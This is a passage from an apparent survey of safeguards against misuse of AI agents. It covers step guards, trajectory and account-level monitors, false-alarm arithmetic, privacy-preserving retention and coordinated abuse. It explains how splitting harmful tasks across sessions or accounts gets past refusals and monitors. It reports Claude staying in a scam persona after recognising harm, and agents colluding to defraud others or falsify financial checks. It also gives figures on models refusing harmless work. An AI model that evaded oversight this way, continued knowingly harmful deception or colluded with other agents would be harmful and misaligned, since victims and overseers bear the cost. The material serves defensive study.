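Reading the history cut the share of missed conversations from 22% to between 4% and 7%. The two monitors that read the full conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on the main set of split tasks, even with a model of only 2 billion parameters.

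The monitor that read each message on its own did surprisingly well on tasks that were supposed to hide their harm. In many of these conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end. In one, it sent a phishing email long before it passed on the stolen passwords. The benchmark therefore contains a lot of overt harm, and a case like the school's would be harder for this monitor to catch.

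Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the goal. Most badly timed flags came too early. The monitor of overall purpose often flagged the user's message just before the agent agreed to it, which seems a good time to prevent misuse. Other flags marked preparatory steps that did no direct harm, where an interruption is harder to justify.

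With most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. These flags should not count as prevented harms, because the agent's refusal had already prevented the harm.

A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic blocking because, as with request classifiers, nearly all the flags would be wrong when misuse is rare.

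### Guards that check each step

StepGuard, the 4-billion-parameter guard from Zheng and colleagues, can check a tool call before it runs or review a finished trajectory. It correctly judged 84.8% of single steps and 83.0% of trajectories, compared with 81.3% and 83.0% for the much larger GPT-5.4.

Sun and colleagues, who also developed the helpfulness–safety score, built a guard that can tell an agent to revise its plan, as well as to proceed or refuse. Before each action, the guard reads the task, history, plan, proposed action and available tools, then gives its decision and reasons. In the school example, it could tell the agent to send the table without the names.

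Both groups tested their guards on AgentHarm. For Sun and colleagues' guard, the harmless scores below follow from the published harm and helpfulness–safety scores.

| Guard | Agent | Harmful work, without and with guard | Harmless work, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 77% → 10% | 86% → 72% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% → 15% | 86% → 77% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 37% → 13% | 91% → 79% |
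| | GPT-5.1 | 22% → 14% | 82% → 74% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 23% → 3% | 71% → 53% |

The guards help most when the agent itself is permissive. With GPT-5.1, harmful and harmless work fell by about the same amount, and the combined score barely changed. StepGuard removed most of the remaining harm but also a quarter of the harmless work, which lowered the combined score from about 0.74 to 0.68.

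### Training the agent to stop itself

A developer can also train the agent to do the check itself. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then either act or call a special refusal tool. The agent made four attempts at each training task. A judge model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one, and training rewarded the attempts that won most often. Because the judge compared whole sequences of actions, nobody had to label individual steps.

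Training halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm, from 0.18 to 0.09, and the model refused 87% of the harmful tasks. It used about a fifth of its tokens for safety reasoning. Phi-4 had refused too many harmless tasks before training. Training cut these refusals by 56% but also made the model somewhat less safe.

The researchers couldn't train GPT-4o or GPT-5, so they gave them only the instructions and the refusal tool. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90% for both models, but GPT-4o also refused 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%. The 0% starting point probably exaggerates the improvement. Without the tool, GPT-5 had a harm score of only 0.11 despite no recorded refusals, so it must often have failed or held back in ways that weren't counted as refusals.

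The agent's own check doesn't need a second model to re-read the history, but it can't catch harm that the agent fails to identify. GPT-4o still attempted a few harmful tasks with the check in place, and its average harm score on those was 0.67, compared with 0.31 across all tasks before the check was added. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model completed these tasks because it didn't identify them as harmful.

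### False alarms over many steps

Each additional check is another chance to interrupt an honest user. Suppose a check wrongly flags a harmless step with probability $f$, and that its errors on different steps are independent. The share of harmless $n$-step tasks with at least one false alarm is then

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For a 1% error rate and 20 steps, this is $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$, so the check interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks.

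| Steps in the task | Interrupted at 1% per step | Interrupted at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 49 | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

Current guards can wrongly flag far more than 1% of safe actions. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the ToolSafe guard wrongly flagged 5.6%, which would interrupt 68% of harmless 20-step tasks. Routine work probably causes fewer errors than the cases in a safety test, but the rate would still have to be much lower. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends publishing results per step and per task, partly because good averages can hide rare, catastrophic chains of actions.

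The 18% figure assumes that false alarms are independent. A 1% error rate per step could interrupt anywhere from 1% of 20-step tasks, if all the false alarms fell on the same few tasks, to 20%, if no task had more than one. The 18% is therefore close to the worst case. A cumulative monitor's errors probably cluster within tasks, because it keeps rereading the same passages.

A final review with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 harmless tasks, compared with 182 for the check on every step. The developer could therefore make the review more sensitive, so that it catches more harm, and still wrongly flag fewer tasks than the check on every step. But a long trajectory may be harder to judge than a single step, so the review's error rate may be higher than 1%. The review also comes too late to prevent the harm it finds.

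Repeated checks also give more chances to catch real harm. If a task has three harmful steps and a check has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one of them 87.5% of the time. Repeated checks don't help with the school's four steps, because none of them looks wrong on its own.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can keep checking during a task and still control false alarms per task. The developer runs the monitor on a set of complete harmless sessions, records the highest suspicion score in each, and sets the threshold so that about 1% of those scores exceed it. This method accounts for the number of steps and doesn't assume that errors on different steps are independent. By the paper's formula, the developer needs at least 299 harmless sessions to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of harmless sessions will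 trigger a false alarm, and future sessions have to resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

The higher threshold misses more bad trajectories. In one of Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, which allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%, this method caught only 36% of them. A version that used the whole sequence of scores instead of just the highest caught 78% and stayed within the limit. The tests concerned wrong answers, and the researchers mention misuse only as a possible application.

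The monitor can also read fewer tokens and raise fewer false alarms by re-reading the history only before actions that could do lasting harm, such as sending, paying, deleting or sharing. If four of the 49 calls in a long task are such actions, evenly spaced with the last at the end, the monitor reads about 144,000 tokens instead of 1.44 million. At a 1% error rate per check, it interrupts 3.9% of harmless tasks instead of 38.9%. The developer has to choose the actions carefully, because a check before every email would catch the school's table, but not if the teacher opened file C on a shared drive.

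## Linking one user's requests across sessions

A monitor that reads a whole session could catch the teacher who matches names to coded exam papers. It would probably miss the same teacher if they got the seating plan in one session and the collection record in another two days later, because most monitors start afresh with each session. The agent doesn't remember the first session either, but the teacher can still combine the two documents.

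Real offenders also spread work over sessions, as the Talos logs and Anthropic's cases show. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants used language models at each stage of recruitment, for example to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests, so no single request revealed the fraud.

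The paper tests how much an offender gains by splitting up a forbidden task, and whether a provider can detect the splitting by comparing one user's requests. The researchers first published it in June 2025 and later added newer models, including GPT-5.

### Misuse uplift

Splitting a task takes effort, and an offender has no reason to bother if an easier route works. Brown and colleagues therefore imagine someone with access to two models. One is weak but has no safeguards, such as a small open-weight model on a home computer. The other is strong and refuses harmful requests. Misuse uplift is what the strong model adds:

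$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful tasks the offender completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 25 tasks out of 100 and the two models together complete 45, the uplift is 20 points. If the weak model already completes 90, the strong one can add at most 10, so its refusals do little to prevent harm.

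### Hard, refused and answerable questions

To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer. Most existing safety tests are unsuitable because a web search or an unguarded open-weight model is enough to solve them.

The strong model also had to refuse the questions, or there would be no safeguard to get around. WMDP, an existing set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, doesn't meet this requirement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of its questions without refusing. Finally, a capable model without safeguards had to be able to answer the questions, since otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that the question was impossible.

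The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, then filtered the results:

| Filter | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,800 |
| Several strong, compliant models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a different count of candidates, 7,500 over three rounds, but the same final 50 questions. The last filter removed 96% of the remaining questions. For nearly every question that Claude refused, weak models had given the correct answer at least twice in five tries, sometimes no doubt by guessing.

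The first filter treats the models' shared answer as correct, so a mistake they all make becomes part of the answer key. Even so, the questions do seem to measure ability in biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions.

### What splitting gained

In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into pieces, sent them to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. The last column shows results for a version of Qwen with extra training in splitting questions. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

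| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split | Split, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

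Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. With models that refused less, an ordinary jailbreak often worked about as well.

The jump from 1.3% to about 50% overstates the uplift, because GPT-5 scored 1.3% only because refusals count as wrong answers. The weak model alone scored about 25%, the same as guessing among four options, so by the paper's own definition GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 26 points. When Qwen answered its own pieces without help, it scored 28% to 33%, which suggests that GPT-5's replies added somewhat less, perhaps 12 to 23 points.

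GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so not all of them looked innocent, and checking each request on its own still stopped some. A test on harmless questions supports the idea that splitting works by avoiding refusals, because splitting a question made the result worse when the strong model was willing to answer it directly.

Uplift also depends on how good the weak model is. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without help, so its users gained nothing from GPT-5 on these questions. Open-weight models have improved a good deal since then, so stopping split requests probably protects less than it did. The researchers point out that a hosted model can still be worth misusing if it runs much faster than a model on a home computer or comes with useful tools, and agents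 usually have tools.

The test has other limits. Each question comes with four possible answers, one of them right, but a person with a real project has no such list and must carry out the work as well as know the answer. The test has only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. A second set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift, partly because models refused fewer of them. All the strong models in the table are more than a year old.

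### Judging the pieces one at a time

For the detection tests, the researchers labelled pieces of their new questions harmful and pieces of ordinary WMDP questions harmless. Both sets covered similar subjects, so a detector couldn't distinguish them by topic alone.

They report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

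Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the examples, including pieces produced by the same splitting model used in the test, which raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Even with that advantage, the classifier rated a harmless piece as more harmful than a harmful one about a quarter of the time.

### Judging the thirty most suspicious requests together

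The account-level monitor uses the same trained classifier as a first step:

1. It scores every request the user sends, in any session.
2. It keeps the 30 requests with the highest scores and drops the rest.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads those 30 together, ordered from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

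A monitor that kept only the latest 30 requests would be simpler, but ordinary requests would soon push out older ones, and an offender could send extra harmless requests to speed this up. Keeping the most suspicious requests solves this as long as the parts of a harmful task look at least slightly more suspicious than most harmless requests.

With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama-3-70B, the larger model, was worse at judging one request but much better at comparing 30, which makes sense because comparing requests takes some reasoning about what they have in common.

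An AUC of 0.86 still allows many false alarms. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct, depending on how much harmless traffic the offenders mixed in. (The paper calls the share of wrong flags a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless users flagged.) If one user in ten in such a test were harmful, those figures would mean that the monitor flagged between 43% and 67% of the harmless users, which is too many for a provider to refuse service to everyone flagged.

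### Recording what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine newer models with tools on split tasks. They used two harmful goals, one in cybercrime and one involving a weapon, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the necessary parts. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one request, 26% when the parts came one by one in a single session, and 37.4% when each part had its own session.

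The effect of splitting differed widely between the models in this average. It made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced essentially nothing towards either goal whether or not the requests were split. Because only two goals were tested, this is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol in general, but it suggests that a model can be hard to misuse this way even without a memory of earlier sessions.

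Their monitor, also called Magnet, keeps a checklist instead of a set of suspicious messages. Experts first list the parts that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the agent produced and ticks the parts that appeared. The monitor then combines the ticks from all of the user's sessions:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_k$$

Each $v$ is a row of ones and zeros for one session, and $\lor$ means "or", so a part counts if it has appeared in any session. For the school, the two parts on the list might be who sat at each desk and which paper came from each desk. Monday's session gives (1, 0), Wednesday's gives (0, 1), and the combined record is (1, 1). The monitor flags a user whose record covers a large enough share of the list.

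Isak and Dressman compared this with two other monitors on 336 test cases. Magnet's precision in the last column is calculated from its other published scores.

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from linking the sessions at all. The last two rows differ by only a handful of cases. But Magnet held up better when the researchers filled the history with copies of one suspicious session. With the most copies, it caught 66% of the attacks, compared with 43% for the other linked monitor.

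The precision figures are far higher than those in the earlier paper, but the tests are very different. Here the harmless cases included ordinary chats from a public collection, which are easier to tell apart from an attack than harmless questions on the same subject as the attack. They also included failed attacks, so flagging someone whose attack had failed counted as a mistake, though a provider might well want to know about that person.

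Magnet ignores what the user says about the purpose of a request. This helps against the false claims of permission that worked so often in the Talos logs, but it also means a true explanation can't help an honest user. Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts.

A checklist that never forgets creates a further problem. Suppose an attack requires four parts, and each of them turns up innocently in 1% of a web developer's sessions. If the parts appear independently, the chance that the developer has ticked all four after $s$ sessions is

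$$\left(1 - 0.99^{s}\right)^4$$

An honest developer who uses the service long enough will eventually look like an attacker. With the invented numbers used here, the chance of this is about 0.5% after 30 sessions and 82% after 300. The provider can let old ticks expire, but then a patient attacker can avoid detection by working slowly.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes another way to choose which requests to compare. Before judging a new request, the monitor searches a wider store of past queries for ones that seem to serve the same purpose. A developer's login page from last year would then matter only if today's request were related to it.

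### One person, one account

These monitors work only if the provider knows which requests belong together. The Brown and Magnet tests both assume that each person keeps one account. An offender who opens several accounts can divide the requests among them, so that no single account's history shows the whole task.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) explains why better analysis of the requests can't fully solve this. Three new accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful task. They could belong to three strangers with innocent reasons, or to one person who will combine the answers at home. If the provider sees the same thing in both cases, any monitor has to treat them alike, so it must either block the strangers or serve the offender.

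The researchers tested ten defences on 91 split tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within those limits, including one that had a perfect key showing which piece of a task each request supplied.

This is a worst case because it assumes the provider cannot connect the accounts. Their analysis also describes a better case, in which honest people who need such work mostly use long-standing accounts. A new account asking for it then stands out, at least until an offender can keep retrying and learn from what gets through. A provider could therefore be stricter with new accounts, though this would also restrict honest newcomers.

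Brown and colleagues note that using extra accounts also has drawbacks, since each may need its own payment method or identity check, and switching between them can look unusual. Providers can make extra accounts harder to get by asking for stronger proof of identity. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) instead try to group similar requests from different accounts, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

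A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and treat many people who share an account as one user. A company with 5,000 employees may send all their requests through a few keys. If one employee builds login pages and another writes password-reset emails, the monitor may wrongly suspect that one person is preparing a fraud. The company knows who sent each request and could attach a code for each employee, without giving names. That would make monitoring and any later investigation much fairer.

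### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and its rivals

Linking sessions requires some record of them, and many businesses had agreements that their AI provider would keep none. Under Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement, the company still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the conversations. Those results help with users who repeatedly set off a classifier. They are much less useful against tasks split into pieces that are designed not to set one off.

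In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring conversations with its most capable models to be stored for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks consist of many attempts at the same forbidden request, and others, such as espionage campaigns, only become recognisable over a longer period. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

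The alternative for customers who can't accept this is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the records and the human review with them. They can also hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta.

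OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity and can use these to decide whether to act. That leaves OpenAI some ability to respond when the customer itself is the problem. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

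| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can review flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
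| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, if a classifier flags the content | OpenAI staff |

"Zero retention" has become a slightly misleading name for these systems, because somebody still stores the conversations. The provider promises that its own staff won't hold or read them. That helps a bank or a law firm, since the data stays under rules it already follows. It matters less to an employee who doesn't want the employer to have a searchable record either.

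The arrangements also leave gaps. While Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was being prepared, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows that the older zero-retention arrangement remains available for its other models, so the company can't search those customers' past conversations for tasks split across sessions. The new privacy protection doesn't cover several features that agents often use, including hosted code execution and Anthropic's connector for outside tools. The system doesn't necessarily block these features, so a developer can accidentally send data outside the arrangement.

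Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so customers can judge the privacy terms but not how well the detection works.

### Wrongly flagged users and appeals

The same error rate is much more serious when flagging accounts than when flagging single requests, because a wrongly flagged user can lose all use of the service instead of one answer.

Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are harmful. Judging sessions separately might catch 45 of them, and linking sessions might catch 75, as in the Magnet test. If the linked monitor also wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, closing every flagged account would stop 30 more offenders but shut out 999 honest customers. Having staff spend 15 minutes reviewing each flagged account instead would take about 270 hours. Help Net Security notes that under Anthropic's new system, the customer has to staff this review.

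The provider should therefore respond to a flag first with a measure it can easily undo. It could send the account's riskier requests to a weaker model, ask for proof of authorisation, or have a person read the linked requests. Immediate suspension makes sense in a few cases, such as when a thief is using a stolen key. Security professionals will trigger such monitors more often than most people, because their normal work includes many of the same steps as an attack. Anthropic's verification programme for them, which has offered three levels of access since October, lets them explain their work before a flag as well as after.

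Appeals depend on what the provider has kept. A checklist like Magnet's could store a few ones and zeros per user instead of whole conversations, which is far better for privacy. But a developer accused of collecting the parts of an attack would need the original sessions to show what the parts were for, and those sessions would be gone. Customer-held storage deals with this fairly well. OpenAI's customers can look up the flagged exchange in their own records and choose whether to share it in an appeal. But the customer company makes that choice, and an employee whose manager accepts the alert may never see the evidence. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such systems.

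A thirty-day record also holds a great deal of private material, yet it covers only half of a task that an offender spreads over two months. Keeping everything for longer would reduce every honest user's privacy to catch a few slow offenders. A more proportionate approach is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep only the few that a first check flags as suspicious, much as the 30-request record does. The user should be able to see that such a record exists, and it should have an expiry date.

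## Finding abuse coordinated over many accounts or agents

Account-level monitoring works when the evidence is in one user's history. Harms that depend on scale, such as the two hundred restaurant reviews, may leave almost no evidence there. Other examples are fake traffic, which makes an obscure account look popular; mass reporting, which can silence someone by making it look as if thousands of people object to them; and influence campaigns, which make a paying client's opinion look like the view of a whole country. The phone study included fake reviews and mass reporting, but ran each task on a single phone.

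### Two hundred reviews

Suppose a restaurant has 60 honest reviews with an average of 3.4 stars out of five. One fake five-star review raises the average to 3.43, which hardly matters. Two hundred of them raise it much further:

$$\frac{60 \times 3.4 + 200 \times 5}{260} \approx 4.63$$

The owner controls 200 accounts on the review site and has an agent post one review from each. One praises the soup, and another complains mildly about the parking.

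The model receives a request for one short review. If it refused all such requests, it would refuse every honest diner who wanted help with the wording.

The provider has the payment details, network address and time of each request, and perhaps its text. If the owner of the agents runs them all through one account, the provider can detect the coordination by counting that account's requests. But a legitimate booking app that sends all its diners' requests through one key might look the same.

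The review site receives all 200 reviews, no matter how the owner produced them. It also has the age of each reviewer's account and may have records of who booked a table.

| How the owner works | Reviews one session contains | Reviews one provider can link | Reviews the site receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider account, one session | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One provider account, 200 sessions | 1 | 200 | 200 |
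| 200 provider accounts | 1 | 1, unless it connects the accounts | 200 |
| Four providers, one account with each | up to 50 | 50 | 200 |
| An open-weight model at home | up to 200 | none | 200 |

### The mass copying of Claude

Connecting accounts is hard but possible. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for unauthorised distillation. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an honest business might also want. The purpose became clear only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

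The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection between them harder to detect, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own services corroborated Anthropic's attribution.

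Anthropic's September report gives larger figures for later campaigns. The periods differ, so the totals don't show who copied fastest.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | not given |
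| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

Dividing the work among many accounts made each one look much less unusual. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. That is heavy use, but a coding agent that sends a request for every step could come close. In one ten-day episode, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over its 5,380 accounts, that would be five to six requests per account per day, so no sensible per-account limit would have caught it.

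Banning accounts one by one achieves little against someone who has thousands. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to prove their identity, and bans those who don't.

These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind the attributions. Anthropic doesn't report how many honest customers its bans and identity checks affected, or estimate how much copying it missed. The second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because resellers serve many customers at once. A shared network is therefore stronger evidence that accounts have the same supplier than that they have the same user.

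### Influence operations and a dating scam

An influence operation may use many fake accounts on a social network but only one account with the AI provider. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account, which it linked to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites had about 70 matching accounts on X, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on their stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

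An ordinary publisher might also ask a model to rewrite news in a fixed format, so the individual requests revealed little. Comparing them would have revealed more, because the operator had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. They also shared infrastructure, which let investigators connect them. Anthropic found the account during a wider investigation of influence operations in the region, before the sites had attracted much of an audience.

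A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics with about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its control panel included a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic's internal detection systems found the company's account. The provider could see the platform being built, which is easier to recognise than a single fake view. Requests for simpler tools are more ambiguous. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence network whose users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks, as a legitimate marketing firm might.

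The largest scam in Anthropic's report used Claude for the conversations themselves. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and charged users to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps would seem genuine.

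Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio's standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible within a conversation. But in a few cases, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway. Better detection of coordination wouldn't fix that failure. Anthropic doesn't report what first exposed the scam, but most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, which the company often catches through general checks for account abuse.

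OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces one campaign from a prompt to the finished posts. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers received over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers received 57, so the size of the existing audience probably mattered more than the text.

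### What can reveal coordination

Investigators usually need several signals to link accounts to one operation. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes X accounts from two apparently separate groups that quoted the same post within a few hours. All the accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that both groups probably belonged to one operation.

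Each kind of signal also has innocent explanations:

| Signal | Example from the cases | How honest users produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment or network details | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | A family uses one bank card, or a university has one network address |
| Timing | Fake news sites published within three minutes of each other | People react to the same news, or a class does the same exercise |
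| Similar text | Six X accounts posted comments from one prompt | Supporters copy a petition's wording, or a model gives many users similar phrases |
| Common target | Two groups quoted the same post | A post or restaurant becomes popular |
| Account age | Most of the fake commenters joined in June and July 2025 | A festival or advertisement brings in new users |

A company that compares every account with every other will find many matches that are coincidences, even if each one is unlikely. Among $n$ accounts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If an innocent pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some signal, about 500,000 innocent pairs will match.

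Requiring a second signal helps, but less than it may seem. Suppose a review site covers 10,000 restaurants, ten of which are running fake campaigns, and 2% of the honest restaurants have a sudden burst of reviews in a given month. A rule that flags bursts would wrongly flag about 200 restaurants. If the site also requires most of the reviewers to be new, and 2% of honest restaurants meet that condition independently, only about four would remain. But a newspaper article can cause a burst and bring in new reviewers at the same time. If a quarter of the honest bursts consist mostly of new users, the site would wrongly flag about 50. (These numbers are invented.)

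Offenders can also change some signals more easily than others. A language model can quickly write 200 different reviews, so checking for similar text is probably becoming less useful. Separate payment cards and network addresses are harder to get. The target is the hardest to disguise, because all 200 reviews have to be about the same restaurant to affect its rating.

### Experiments with groups of agents

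Records of real campaigns can't show what would have happened without coordination. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested the effect of coordination on a simulated social network with 10 fraudulent agents and 100 honest ones. The fraudsters had instructions to persuade as many others as possible to transfer money. They could post, comment and send private messages, and they could recognise each other's posts. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the honest agents when they could also plan together in private, compared with 17% when they couldn't.

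With DeepSeek-R1, 41% of the honest agents heard privately from at least two fraudsters, compared with only 6% with the less successful DeepSeek-V3. A platform could look for such shared targets as a sign of coordination, but it would have to monitor who contacts whom in private.

Ren and colleagues tested three defences against DeepSeek-V3, which defrauded 15% of the honest agents without any defence. Warning labels on posts and private chats reduced this to 10%. A monitor that read each agent's public activity and banned suspicious agents reduced it to 3%. Instructing all the honest agents to warn each other about fraud reduced it to 2%, and instructing only half of them worked nearly as well.

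The result for warning labels may be due to chance, because the researchers report 11% and 12% in other comparisons for what appears to be the same set-up without defences. The larger reductions are more convincing. The monitor caught 74.5% of the fraudulent agents and never banned an honest one, but a run contained only 100 honest agents. With no errors in 100, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 30,000 wrongful bans on a network with a million honest users.

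The victims are the weakest part of the simulation, since they were also language models. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of them when they ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% when they ran on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B and 1% when they ran on DeepSeek-V3 itself. These percentages therefore can't be used to predict how many people would lose money. The finding that private planning helps fraudsters is more likely to apply to real fraud, because human gangs also share information about victims and vouch for each other.

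Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, studied a different problem, in which some agents inside one company's system have been corrupted. Seven agents handled simulated financial requests. They checked matters such as risk, fraud and compliance before a fixed rule approved or rejected each transfer. In the collusion tests, several agents made small false changes that supported one another. For example, one altered the account while another lowered the risk rating. The researchers compared five settings:

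| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, one corrupted agent | Attacks that succeeded, several colluding | Harmless requests handled, collusion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% | 98% |
| Prompt only | 57% | 63% | 98% |
| LlamaFirewall | 33% | 44% | 73% |
| ToolSafe | 47% | 63% | 93% |
| IntegrityGuard | 25% | 12% | 60% |

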